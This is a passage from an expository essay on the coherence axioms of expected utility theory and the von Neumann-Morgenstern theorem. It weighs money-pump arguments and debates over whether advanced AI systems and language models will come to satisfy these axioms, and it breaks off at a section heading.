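# Which coherence axioms an AI agent's choices must satisfy to count as rational

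## Preferences, lotteries and the four axioms

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose, given what it believes and wants. On the orthodox account, expected utility theory, a rational agent may want almost anything, as long as its preferences are consistent with one another. The conditions for this consistency are called coherence axioms. The best-known set consists of completeness, transitivity, continuity and substitution, and it descends from the utility theory that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Textbooks on artificial intelligence (AI) have since adopted the axioms as a definition of a rational agent, which may be a person, a company or a program that repairs code.

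Some philosophers reject the definition because they think an agent can break one or more of the axioms without being irrational. Others object that an agent could satisfy all four and still be irrational, because its beliefs are absurd or its choices have nothing to do with its reasons. Both objections are hard to judge without the axioms in exact form, and the exact form of the fourth matters more than one might expect.

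### Preferences and lotteries

An agent weakly prefers X to Y (X ⪰ Y) when it ranks X at least as high as Y. Indifference and strict preference are defined in terms of weak preference. The agent is indifferent between X and Y (X ∼ Y) when X ⪰ Y and Y ⪰ X. It strictly prefers X to Y (X ≻ Y) when X ⪰ Y holds and Y ⪰ X does not. These definitions alone allow both X ⪰ Y and Y ⪰ X to be false.

Agents rarely know exactly what their actions will lead to, so the theory covers rankings of lotteries as well as of plain outcomes. The lottery [p: X, 1−p: Y] yields X with probability p and Y otherwise, and X and Y may themselves be lotteries. A program that submits a patch with a 70% chance of working has in effect chosen [0.7: working patch, 0.3: broken patch]. The probabilities are given as part of each option. Outside games of chance, an agent usually has to estimate them itself, so its beliefs have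 to be evaluated too.

### The four axioms

Completeness is the condition that, for any options X and Y, X ⪰ Y or Y ⪰ X. A diner choosing between soup and curry must rank one dish higher or rank the two equally. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, defend the axiom by arguing that an agent has to act, and that by acting it prefers one outcome to the other, explicitly or implicitly. That is a good argument if a preference is just a disposition to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that completeness then holds automatically, but that it is open to doubt if a preference is a judgement about which option is better. A diner who says "soup" because the waiter is hovering may have made no such judgement, and may have a preferential gap, neither preferring one dish nor ranking the two equally.

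Transitivity requires that if X ⪰ Y and Y ⪰ Z, then X ⪰ Z. A commuter who likes the train at least as much as the bus, and the bus at least as much as driving, must like the train at least as much as driving. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades in which an agent with cyclical preferences pays to end up where it started. Together with completeness, transitivity also implies that if X is strictly preferred to Y (X ≻ Y) and Y ⪰ Z, then X ≻ Z.

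Continuity concerns three options in strict order. If X ≻ Y and Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities p and q, each above 0 and below 1, such that

[p: X, 1−p: Z] ≻ Y and Y ≻ [q: X, 1−q: Z].

In words, the agent prefers a gamble between the best and worst options to the middle option if the chance of the worst is small enough, and prefers the middle option to the gamble if the chance of the best is small enough. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, many people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, which means accepting a minuscule chance that a car will kill them, even though they think they would never accept a chance of death for $10. Many authors state continuity differently, as the claim that there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between Y and [p: X, 1−p: Z]. Given the other three axioms, with the fourth in its strict form,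 each form of continuity implies the other, and the one with indifference is easier to use when building a utility function.

Substitution is the condition that swapping one part of a lottery for something better makes the whole lottery better, and that swapping it for something the agent ranks level leaves the lottery's rank alone. Formally, for any Z and any p above 0 and below 1:

if X ≻ Y, then [p: X, 1−p: Z] ≻ [p: Y, 1−p: Z];

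if X ∼ Y, then [p: X, 1−p: Z] ∼ [p: Y, 1−p: Z].

Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, illustrates the first line with a coin toss that decides which of two trips the winner takes. If the first trip now comes with some travel money and the second is unchanged, anyone who would rather have the money should prefer the new toss to the old one.

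### "Substitution" and "independence"

Philosophers and economists usually call the fourth axiom independence, because the ranking of X against Y should not depend on what Z is. AI course materials tend to call it substitutability. The two names cover overlapping conditions, so it helps to check which condition an author means.

The name "substitution" best fits the version for indifferent options. Bruda (2023), in *CS 316*, an AI course at Bishop's University, and the University of Toronto's *2534 Lecture 2* both call it substitutability. According to Fishburn and Wakker (1995), in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, the mathematician John Nash and the economist Jacob Marschak published this version in 1950. Von Neumann and Morgenstern never wrote it down. They mixed whole classes of lotteries among which the agent is indifferent, where a modern author would mix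 single lotteries. All members of a class count as the same thing, so exchanging one for another cannot change a mixture, and the axiom holds without being stated. This confused readers for years, until the economist Edmond Malinvaud explained it in 1952. *Nash was a first to axiomatize expected utility* (Bleichrodt, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes independence as a condition that von Neumann and Morgenstern should have stated.

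Gustafsson identifies the version for strict preference as part of the standard axiomatization, which he takes from a 1967 proof by Jensen. The section *Axioms of rationality* in LaValle's textbook on planning algorithms also starts from strict preference. Other authors use weak preference. Poole and Mackworth state substitutability in one direction: if X ⪰ Y, then a lottery containing X is weakly preferred to the same lottery with Y in its place. The same condition is called independence in the Stanford encyclopedia. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski states it as an "if and only if" on the Alignment Forum's wiki.

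Fishburn and Wakker report that the indifferent, weak and strict versions are equivalent "in the presence of suitable ordering and continuity conditions", but it matters which conditions count as suitable. Suppose a perfectionist coding agent faces only two outcomes, a full fix and a broken build. It strictly prefers a guaranteed full fix to everything else, and it is indifferent between a broken build and any lottery that doesn't guarantee the fix, even one with a 99% chance of it. Its preferences are complete and transitive. Continuity as stated above never applies, because the axiom concerns three ranks and this agent has only two. The version for indifferent options also holds, because swapping one uncertain prospect for another inside a lottery leaves the result uncertain and therefore at the bottom. The one-directional weak version holds for much the same reason.

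Yet no utility function fits this agent. If the full fix has a higher utility than the broken build, then a 99% chance of the full fix must have a higher expected utility than a broken build for sure, but the agent does not prefer it. The strict version of the fourth axiom excludes this agent, because it requires anyone who prefers a full fix to a broken build to prefer a lottery with some chance of a full fix to the same lottery with a broken build in its place. Strengthening continuity so that a tiny change in probability cannot cause a jump in rank would also exclude the perfectionist, but it is simpler to include strict preference in the fourth axiom, as the formal statement above does.

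### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, and the agent has preferences over all the lotteries that one can make from them. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is then as follows. The agent's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and substitution if and only if there is a function u, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that for all lotteries L and M

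L ⪰ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M).

Here EU(L), the expected utility of L, is the sum of the utilities of L's outcomes, each weighted by its probability: p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …. The theorem also assumes that a lottery over lotteries is worth the same as the plain lottery that gives each outcome the same overall probability.

One direction of the proof constructs u. Completeness and transitivity put the outcomes in order, so there is a best and a worst. (If the agent is indifferent among all outcomes, each gets utility 0 and the construction is finished.) The best outcome gets utility 1 and the worst gets 0. By continuity, any outcome in between has some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome and the lottery [p: best, 1−p: worst]. That p is the outcome's utility. By substitution, each outcome in any lottery can be replaced with its matching lottery between best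 and worst without changing the rank of the whole. Multiplying out the stages leaves a single lottery between the best and worst outcomes, in which the chance of the best outcome equals the expected utility of the original lottery. The agent therefore prefers whichever of two lotteries reduces to the larger chance of the best outcome.

In this construction, an outcome's utility is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst outcome otherwise.

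A coding agent makes a convenient example. It ranks a full fix (F) above a partial fix (P), and a partial fix above a broken build (B). It is indifferent between the partial fix and a lottery with a 0.6 chance of the full fix and a 0.4 chance of the broken build:

F ≻ P ≻ B, and P ∼ [0.6: F, 0.4: B].

The recipe gives u(F) = 1 and u(B) = 0, and the indifference gives

u(P) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

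Now let the agent choose between two strategies for repairing a program. A bold rewrite amounts to the lottery L = [0.5: F, 0.3: P, 0.2: B]. A cautious patch amounts to M = [0.1: F, 0.9: P]. Their expected utilities are

EU(L) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.68,

EU(M) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64.

If the agent satisfies the axioms, it must prefer the bold rewrite, even though the rewrite breaks the build one time in five and the cautious patch never does. We can check this without utilities by replacing the partial fix in each lottery with its equivalent, the 0.6 chance of a full fix. This turns the rewrite into a 0.5 + 0.18 = 0.68 chance of a full fix and otherwise a broken build, and the patch into a 0.1 + 0.54 = 0.64 chance. If the agent still chooses the patch, either it has violated an axiom or the 0.6 figure is wrong. The choice alone does not show which explanation is correct,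 or which axiom was violated.

The choice between the rewrite and the patch depends on more than the order of the three outcomes. Suppose the agent had ranked them in the same order but had been indifferent between the partial fix and a 0.9 chance of the full fix. Then u(P) = 0.9, the rewrite scores 0.77, and the patch scores 0.91, so the patch now ranks above the rewrite. Completeness and transitivity alone give an ordinal utility function, whose numbers show only the order of the outcomes. The other two axioms make the distances between the numbers meaningful.

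The scale is still a matter of convention, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each leaves the ranking of lotteries unchanged. Utilities of 6, 2 and −4 would represent the coding agent's preferences as well as 1, 0.6 and 0. Utilities therefore cannot be compared across agents without some further assumption. Even if two coding agents both give the partial fix a utility of 0.6, it does not follow that a partial fix matters equally to both.

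Expected utility differs from expected money. *Preferences and Utility*, a section in the second edition of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, describes an agent that prefers $300,000 to an even chance of $1,000,000 or nothing, although the gamble is worth $500,000 on average. The same agent prefers the gamble to $275,000. The axioms allow both preferences. If the utility of $1,000,000 is set at 1 and that of nothing at 0, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5, so the agent's preferences imply a utility above 0.5 for $300,000 and below 0.5 for $275,000.

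### The textbook definition of a rational agent

Poole and Mackworth define an agent as rational if it obeys six axioms, namely the four above (with substitutability in its weak form), monotonicity and decomposability. Under monotonicity, an agent that strictly prefers X to Y also strictly prefers whichever of two lotteries between X and Y gives the larger chance of X. Under decomposability, which they nickname "no fun in gambling", the agent is indifferent between lotteries that give the same outcomes with the same overall probabilities, even if one of them unfolds in several stages.

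The definition is less demanding than these two additions make it look. Decomposability is the assumption about lotteries over lotteries that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires anyway. Monotonicity follows from the strict version of substitution. If an agent prefers X to Y, it must prefer a 0.7 chance of X to a 0.5 chance of X, with Y otherwise in both cases, because the lotteries differ only in a portion with probability 0.2, which contains X in the first and Y in the second. Poole and Mackworth have to list monotonicity separately because their weak substitutability does not rule out the perfectionist coding agent. Monotonicity does, since that agent is indifferent between a 99% chance of a full fix and a 1% chance.

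The definition does not restrict what the agent wants. An agent that ranks a broken build above a full fix can meet it, provided its preferences are consistent. Poole and Mackworth write that rationality imposes no conditions on the shape of the utility function, and they leave readers to decide whether the technical definition "matches your intuitive notion of rationality". They also grant that prospect theory, a psychological theory on which people weigh gains and losses from where they currently stand, predicts human decisions better than utility theory does. They still use utility theory for artificial agents because a good description of people need not be the best design for a machine. The definition is therefore a standard for building agents, and whether any existing system meets it is an empirical question.

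### Two kinds of standard

A choice-based standard tests only whether an agent's choices or preferences are consistent with one another, and the four axioms are the leading example. An attitude-based standard also considers whether the agent's choices fit its beliefs, intentions and reasons. Hausman (2023), in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, gives the shortest statement of the attitude-based idea, that to choose rationally is to respond properly to reasons. He calls this accurate but unhelpful, since there are many ways of failing to respond properly. He also notes that "choice" may refer to deliberation or to the resulting action, and that economists mean the action. The two standards can give different results for the coding agent. Suppose it ranks every lottery exactly as the utilities 1, 0.6 and 0 require, but it picks the bold rewrite while believing that this particular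 rewrite will certainly break the build. Its rankings are consistent, but its choice makes no sense given what it believes, and only an attitude-based standard can detect that failure.

### Recording a language model's choice

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and what counts as its "choice" depends on how the tester records it. The common method is forced choice, in which the prompt describes two options, labels them A and B, and instructs the model to answer with one letter. This leaves no room for "neither", so the answers will look complete whether or not the model's preferences are. Models usually draw their tokens partly at random, so a careful tester asks the same question many times. If the answer is A in 14 trials out of 20, the tester still has to decide whether to count that as a strict preference, as indifference or as noise. If the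 model answers A both before and after the tester swaps the two descriptions, the answers show a bias toward the letter or position and don't show which option the model prefers. Where the developer permits it, testers can instead read the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens "A" and "B", which gives a finer measure from a single run.

Two other settings can change the result. The first is whether the model writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, as many models can. That reasoning differs from run to run, so the token probabilities for the final answer depend on it as well as on the question. The second is the version of the model, which the tester must also report. A base model has learned only to continue text, so when it answers "A" it may be imitating documents that contain such questions. A post-trained model has had further training, typically to follow instructions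 and decline some requests, and that training may itself have made it favor one option.

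## The view that all four axioms are required because violators can be exploited

A model that picks A over B, B over C and C over A violates transitivity, but that alone does not show that it is irrational. Defenders of the four axioms need a reason, beyond mathematical neatness, why an agent should satisfy them. Their best-known reason is that an agent that violates the axioms can lose things it values and get nothing in return.

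### The money pump

Take an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It owns A and 10 units of money, and each preference is strong enough that the agent will pay 1 unit to act on it. A trader offers C in exchange for A and 1 unit, and the agent accepts because it prefers C to A. The trader then offers B for C, and finally A for B, each time for another unit. The agent accepts both offers, so its holdings change as follows:

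A and 10 units → C and 9 units → B and 8 units → A and 7 units.

The agent has what it started with and is 3 units poorer, and the trader can begin again.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book-length defence of the axioms, Gustafsson (2022) shows how a fairly sensible person could end up with such preferences. In 1955 an academic must choose between a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. When two salaries are close, the academic goes by prestige, and so prefers the full professorship to the associate one and the associate one to the assistant one. But a difference of $1,000 outweighs prestige, so the academic prefers the assistant professorship to the full one. A dean who charges $20 for each change of contract can collect $60 and leave the academic with the original offer.

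The argument requires no assumption about what the academic should want. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, illustrates this with pizza toppings. There are six ways to rank onions, pineapple and mushrooms without ties, and any of them keeps the eater from paying to swap toppings in a circle. The agent in the example has done badly by its own preferences, because it prefers A and 10 units to A and 7, and it could have kept the 10 by refusing every offer. The blog post *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) describes the general pattern, in which a philosopher infers that an attitude is irrational from the bad choices it leads to.

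Could the agent escape by never paying for a swap? Gustafsson replies that anyone who strictly prefers X to Y must prefer it by some margin. There is then a slightly worse version of X, written X⁻, that still beats Y:

X ≻ X⁻ ≻ Y.

The trader only has to set the price within that margin. Gustafsson also doesn't think it matters that few agents will ever meet such a trader. He argues that these preferences are already irrational if some possible situation would force an agent who has them to act irrationally, because an agent's rationality should not depend on its luck.

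### An agent that sees the pump coming

The agent above treats each offer as if it were the last. Suppose instead that it knows about all three offers in advance, and that trading stops as soon as it refuses one. It can then use backward induction, working out what it would do at the end and reasoning back to the start. With B and 8 units, it would accept the last trade and finish with A and 7 units. Accepting the second trade therefore leads to A and 7 units, so the agent would refuse it and keep C and 9 units, which it prefers. Accepting the first trade therefore leads to C and 9 units, which it prefers to A and 10, so it accepts the first trade and then stops.

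If the trader had planned four offers, the agent would refuse the first, because it would foresee ending up with B and 8 units and would rather keep A and 10. Either way, it never pays for something it could have kept for free.

This is a serious problem for the simple pump. Wlodek Rabinowicz, a philosopher at Lund University, describes the exploiter in such arguments as a bookie who knows no more than the agent. If the agent loses only because the trader hid the later offers, the fault may lie in its information rather than its preferences. The argument requires a pump that works on an agent that knows the whole scheme.

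One remedy, described by Gustafsson, is a trader who repeats an offer after a refusal, up to three offers in all, and charges only for the final swap back to A. Backward induction now leads the agent to accept every trade and finish with A⁻. But this reasoning requires the agent to assume that it would choose rationally even at points it could reach only by first choosing irrationally. It is hard to see why it should assume this after a mistake. If it expects further mistakes, it may rationally turn down the first trade, and then the pump fails.

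Gustafsson's better design, the Upfront Money Pump, asks for the money first. The agent holds A, and any trade it accepts ends the game.

1. The trader offers A⁻ for A, which amounts to asking for a payment in exchange for nothing.
2. If the agent refuses, the trader offers B for A.
3. If the agent refuses again, the trader offers C for A.

At the last offer, the agent would take C, since it prefers C to A. Refusing B at the second offer would therefore lead to C, and the agent prefers B to C, so it would take B. Refusing to pay at the first offer would therefore lead to B, and the agent prefers A⁻ to B, so it pays to avoid later offers that it knows it would accept.

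The argument no longer needs an assumption about what the agent would do after a mistake. Suppose the agent could reach the third offer without having chosen irrationally. It would then take C. It could have predicted this at the second offer, so refusing B there meant taking C over B. That was irrational, which contradicts the supposition. By the same reasoning, the agent cannot reach the second offer without a mistake, so it must pay at the first. Gustafsson extends the scheme until the agent pays more than $1,000,000. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) avoid the same assumption in a money pump against ambiguity aversion, the tendency to prefer known risks to unknown ones.

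An agent could still decide at the start to refuse every offer and then stick to that plan, which would let it keep A without paying anything. Gustafsson rejects this defense because he thinks the rationality of a choice depends only on the outcomes the agent can still reach. At the third offer, the agent can have either C or A and prefers C, and on his view its earlier plan gives it no reason to take A.

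The strength of this answer depends on what a preference is. If a preference is a disposition to choose, an agent that reliably keeps A when the third offer arrives does not prefer C to A in that situation, so there is no cycle to exploit. If a preference is a judgement about which option is better, the determined agent still has cyclic preferences but avoids losing money. Gustafsson must then also claim that acting against one's present judgement for the sake of a plan is irrational, and many people who have kept a promise to themselves will disagree.

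An agent might also deny that its preferences are cyclic by redescribing the options. Gustafsson considers a traveller who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. The traveller can explain that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when it is Rome. "Staying at home" then covers two different outcomes, and the cycle disappears. Without some limit, such redescription would excuse any behaviour. For example, the agent facing the upfront pump could count "A⁻ when I could have kept A" as a separate outcome and rank it last. Gustafsson would treat two outcomes as different only if an agent may rationally care about the difference. An agent may rationally care about cowardice, but he argues that it may not rationally care about having missed a chance to keep A.

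The rule rescues the argument, but it requires someone to decide which differences an agent may rationally care about. The choice-based standard was supposed to avoid such judgments about an agent's tastes.

### From cycles to full transitivity

The money pumps described so far show at most that an agent should not have a cycle of strict preferences. Transitivity is a stronger requirement. If preferences are complete, every violation of transitivity has the form X ⪰ Y, Y ⪰ Z and Z ≻ X, where the first two rankings may be indifferences.

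Suppose a coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar (cup X) and two (cup Y), or between two and three (cup Z), and is indifferent in both cases, but can taste the difference between one and three and prefers three. The drinker will pay 1 unit to move from X to Z. But the drinker can refuse a free swap from Z to Y or from Y to X, so the money pump may fail.

The trader can restart it with small bribes. If the drinker really is indifferent between two cups, any extra payment should settle the matter. Suppose the trader charges 1 unit for the move to Z and pays out 0.1 for each of the other two swaps. The drinker ends with the original cup and 0.8 units less. Writing X − 0.8 for cup X with 0.8 units less money, the drinker's preferences are

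X − 0.8 ≻ Y − 0.9 ≻ Z − 1 ≻ X ≻ X − 0.8.

This is a cycle of strict preferences, and Gustafsson's upfront money pump works for cycles of any length. His own argument for transitivity relies on a similar assumption, that an agent who is indifferent between two options will prefer one if the other is made slightly worse.

The assumption fails for preferential gaps, since a small improvement to one option does not close a gap. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C, violates transitivity without having cyclic preferences. Defenders have to establish completeness before they can rule this agent out, so the argument for full transitivity can be no stronger than the argument for completeness. Gustafsson offers a money pump for completeness too, but Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems*, denies that the theorems people cite show that agents who violate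 completeness can be exploited.

A separate argument for substitution uses a sequence of choices in which an agent who violates the axiom pays to change a gamble and later pays to change it back. Gustafsson claims only something close to a money pump for continuity. So even if exploitable choices are irrational, the argument does not support all four axioms equally well.

### Omohundro and Yudkowsky on advanced AI

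The claim that rationality requires the axioms needs different support from the claim that advanced AI systems will come to satisfy them. Gustafsson states that he is not trying to show that acyclic preferences are useful, and he treats the odds of meeting an exploiter as irrelevant. Those odds matter a great deal for a prediction about AI. In another respect the prediction needs less support, because it does not depend on exploitable agents being irrational. An agent that loses 3 units because it could not see the next offer may be perfectly rational, but a developer may still want to prevent such losses.

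The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2007 and 2008 that we should expect advanced AI systems to make themselves coherent. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats his example of an agent that prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland, and so wastes a lot of money on taxis from each city to the next. If an AI system's preferences keep leading to losses like this, it has an incentive to repair them, and this should be easier for it than for a person because it is made of code.

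Yudkowsky argues from what competent behaviour looks like, without needing the system to rewrite itself. One of his examples is Robert, a hospital administrator with a budget of $100,000,000 who cares only about saving as many lives as possible. Suppose Robert pays $1,000,000 for a liver transplant that saves one life and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three. By cancelling the transplant and buying the machine, he would save two more lives and have $900,000 left over. If no improvement of this kind remains, we can describe his spending as if he put a single price on a life, setting aside options too large for his budget. Robert may never have thought of such a price and may find the idea repugnant.

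Yudkowsky extends this to agents that want several things. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, so however much she values oranges, she has lost 3 apples and gained nothing. An agent that avoids this kind of waste must behave as if it exchanged the things it wants at consistent rates, which a utility function represents. Yudkowsky uses further arguments about bets to extend the idea to probabilities.

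His conclusion is more careful than critics sometimes suggest. He grants that full coherence usually takes too much computation in complicated problems. But an advanced AI's mistakes might all be too subtle for people to notice, and then people would do best to think of it as if it had consistent preferences. He says that by default such a system would look to us at least approximately like an expected utility maximizer. He also admits that his examples are intuitive arguments that a theorem should exist, and he refers readers who want an actual theorem to the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem.

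The examples are persuasive partly because we know from the start what the agents want. Robert wants lives saved, and Alice wants fruit. If we did not know that, we could not tell a wasteful trade from a sensible one.

### Bales's three premises

The philosopher Adam Bales reconstructs the argument as one about whether AI systems will behave as if they maximized expected utility, whatever happens inside them. He interprets preferences as dispositions to choose. The argument then needs three premises: that violating any of the axioms exposes an agent to a sure loss, that advanced AI will not be open to such losses, and that knowing an AI behaves like an expected utility maximizer helps us predict what it will do. Bales rejects all three, though he thinks a weaker claim holds in each case.

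The first premise is that violating any axiom exposes an agent to a sure loss. Bales thinks this fails for continuity. An agent might prefer A to B and B to C but never trade B for a gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. It would pay a penny to remove a risk of C, whether that risk was 10%, 1% or 0.001%. This is not a sure loss, because the agent gets something it wants for its penny, though the choice may look foolish. Bales mentions an AI that assigns infinite disvalue to infinitely many people suffering, and he does not find it obvious that such a system would have to change.

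He sees a few ways to repair the premise. One could argue that AI will avoid these odd payments as well, which he doubts. One could drop continuity and use a weaker mathematical model, which might predict very little. Or one could keep continuity while acknowledging that it is a simplifying assumption. The last two seem reasonable, but neither restores the original claim that avoiding exploitation is enough to make an agent an expected utility maximizer.

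The premise that advanced AI will avoid exploitation is more plausible. Developers work hard to make systems capable, keep the ones that perform well, and increasingly use AI to improve AI. If being exploitable makes a system less capable, this effort should make systems less exploitable. Bales replies that effort does not always have this effect. Company boards operate under commercial pressure, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board's preferences are then cyclic, even if each director's are transitive. A chair who controls the order of the votes could steer that board to any of the three outcomes, yet companies tolerate this.

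Bales then weighs the benefits of satisfying the axioms against the drawbacks. Exploitable preferences do damage only if someone knows about them and is willing and able to exploit them. Such a person can often use fraud, threats or better information instead, and the axioms don't protect against these. Making a system consistent also takes effort that developers could use to teach it about finance, for example, and exact expected utility maximization over detailed descriptions of the world is computationally intractable. Consistency can also be undesirable by the system's own preferences. Suppose an AI with cyclic preferences ranks C above A, and it designs a successor with consistent preferences that rank A above C. The successor will use resources to get A instead of C, which is worse by the original AI's preferences than wasting them.

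The point about successors is clever but probably minor, because human developers still decide most of what goes into the next system. The point about hypothetical exploiters is stronger and applies to both Omohundro's and Yudkowsky's arguments. It is compatible with a more modest claim that Bales himself finds plausible, which is that development may push AI systems towards coherence in the situations they are likely to meet, especially where exploitation is a real threat.

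Bales objects to the premise about prediction on the grounds that any behaviour maximizes expected utility for some utility function. Suppose an agent trades an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time. We can describe it as liking bananas best at time 1, carrots best at time 2 and apples best at time 3, which removes the cycle from its preferences. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, by the researcher Katja Grace, gives a more familiar example. People pay airlines to take them away and bring them home again, and nobody thinks the airline has money-pumped them.

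Gustafsson can answer this with his limit on redescription, because his subject is what agents may rationally care about. Someone predicting an AI's behavior can't use the same answer, since the AI may care about things that no one could rationally care about. They need independent evidence about the AI's goals. Bales suggests that evidence from current training methods might help, or an argument that successful agents tend to have simple goals. But predictions may then rest mostly on that evidence and very little on the axioms.

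### When would an incoherent system change itself?

Omohundro's argument involves a system that notices its own incoherence and repairs it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), also by Grace, asks what would have to be true for that to happen without outside intervention, and lists roughly four conditions:

- The system can detect the incoherence, which may be hard if it consists in a logical relation among many preferences that the system cannot easily inspect.
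- The realistic chance of loss is large enough for the system to give the problem priority.
- The possibility of loss motivates the system to become coherent. It might instead conclude that losing money is good, since the loss is the sum of several exchanges that were each good.
- The system is able to change its own preferences.

The condition about motivation is the least obvious, and it exposes a gap in the pump argument. An agent with cyclic preferences approves of each trade in the cycle but disapproves of their combined result. For the argument to work, something must lead the agent to give priority to its judgment of the combined result. People usually do this, but the cyclic preferences alone don't determine whether a machine would.

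AI Impacts notes that similar conditions might hold for an outsider with power over the system, such as its developer. This route is more likely for commercial AI agents, because someone else bears the losses. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that if a model's choices run in a cycle, the other party to a deal can use the model to take wealth from the person it acts for. That person has a strong motive to complain or switch products, even if the model has no motive to change. But the outsider wants the model to choose as the outsider would, and consistent preferences for the wrong things would not help. Customers therefore push for models that serve them well, which may make the models more coherent as a side effect.

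AI Impacts concludes that there is some pressure towards coherence, which it calls a "coherence force", but that it may often be too weak to matter. It guesses that an agent that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to develop an unrelated desire. If so, a more coherent agent would resemble its earlier self but work against itself less. The guess is plausible for small inconsistencies, but a three-way cycle of preferences has no midpoint, so the agent has to give up one of them outright.

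### Language models that an opponent could exploit

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, describes work by Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025), who found incoherent probability estimates and intransitive preference orderings in language models. They observed that an opponent could exploit the orderings with money pumps and the estimates with Dutch books, which are sets of bets that look fair by the model's own probabilities but together lose money whatever happens. They also discuss processing the models' outputs afterwards to reduce the problem. Andrews's account supports the claim that such exploitation is possible, but it does not report how large the losses were.

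*Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) found that ChatGPT was open to Dutch books because it did not identify differently worded statements as logically equivalent. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models for forecasts about events constructed from stock returns, then computed the largest profit an opponent could guarantee by betting against the answers. They found substantial incoherence, which irrelevant details in the context could increase tenfold.

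A calculated profit of this kind shows that a model's answers are inconsistent with one another. It is weaker evidence than a money pump in Gustafsson's sense, which requires an agent that knows the whole scheme and pays anyway. To test for that, an experimenter could take a model whose separate answers form a cycle, describe all the offers of the Upfront Money Pump in a single prompt, and see whether the model hands over the money. If the model refused every offer, the experimenter would still have to work out whether it was sticking to a plan, whether it had recognized a famous puzzle from its training data, or whether the original cycle was noise.

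### What would show that training or competition favours the axioms

The simplest evidence would be that later versions of a model commit fewer violations than earlier ones on the same test, without anyone having trained them for consistency. Andrews cites some evidence of this kind from Chandak and colleagues (2025), who used reinforcement learning to reward a model for forecasting real outcomes and found that its related forecasts also became harder to exploit. He also reports that models that write out more reasoning before they answer comply better with the four axioms. The evidence on preferences is less settled. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found that larger models largely satisfy the expected utility axioms, but *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) used a different test and concluded that language models are still some way from being fully coherent agents.

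*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proves that a model which has learned to predict text perfectly can still be incoherent. Suppose people writing in one language affirm a statement more often than people writing in another. A perfect text predictor will reproduce the difference, and may give the statement a probability of 0.6 when asked in the first language and 0.4 when asked in the second. An opponent can sell the model a bet on the statement at 0.6, buy it back at 0.4, and keep 0.2 whether or not the statement is true. More training of the same kind will not remove the gap, because the model already does what that training rewards. Rewarding correct forecasts might remove it, since the truth of the statement does not depend on the language of the question.

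Developers could also train for coherence directly. Andrews proposes penalties that measure how far a model's answers are from satisfying a set of axioms, without needing human labels. If developers adopt these penalties and they work, AI systems will come closer to satisfying the axioms because people chose to train them that way. That would not confirm Omohundro's prediction that systems repair themselves, or the idea that capable systems become coherent whatever their developers intend.

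Evidence about competition is harder to get. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) cites the suggestion that markets may drive out agents with intransitive preferences. One could test this by letting AI purchasing agents trade with counterparties that are free to search for cycles in their preferences, and recording how much the agents lose, whether their owners notice, and whether the replacements have fewer cycles. The replacements would probably be more capable in general, so one would also need to compare them with equally capable models that had never faced an exploiter. One would also have to test goods the agents had never traded, because a model that has only learned to refuse one kind of swap may be as intransitive as before about everything else.

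Cyclic preferences can cost an agent money on every round of trading, while violating continuity leads to no sure loss. So if exploitation is what makes AI systems coherent, cyclic preferences should disappear sooner than violations of continuity, and soonest in markets where someone is looking for them to exploit. If both declined together, in markets with and without exploiters, general improvements in capability would be the better explanation.

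## The view that a rational agent may leave some options unranked

Much of the case for the four axioms depends on completeness. Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, substitution and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete, and they can't rely on that assumption if a rational agent may leave some options unranked. A single utility function also can't represent an agent with incomplete preferences.

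Robert Aumann published a utility theory without completeness in 1962. He thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms. People violate the others too, but he found this one hard to accept even as an ideal. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, goes further and argues that rationality requires neither completeness nor transitivity. He replaces them with a condition named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura, which forbids any chain of weak preferences that returns to its starting point and includes a strict preference. A commuter who prefers the train to the bus and the bus to driving, but does not rank the train against driving, violates transitivity but meets Suzumura's condition.

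### The small-improvement test

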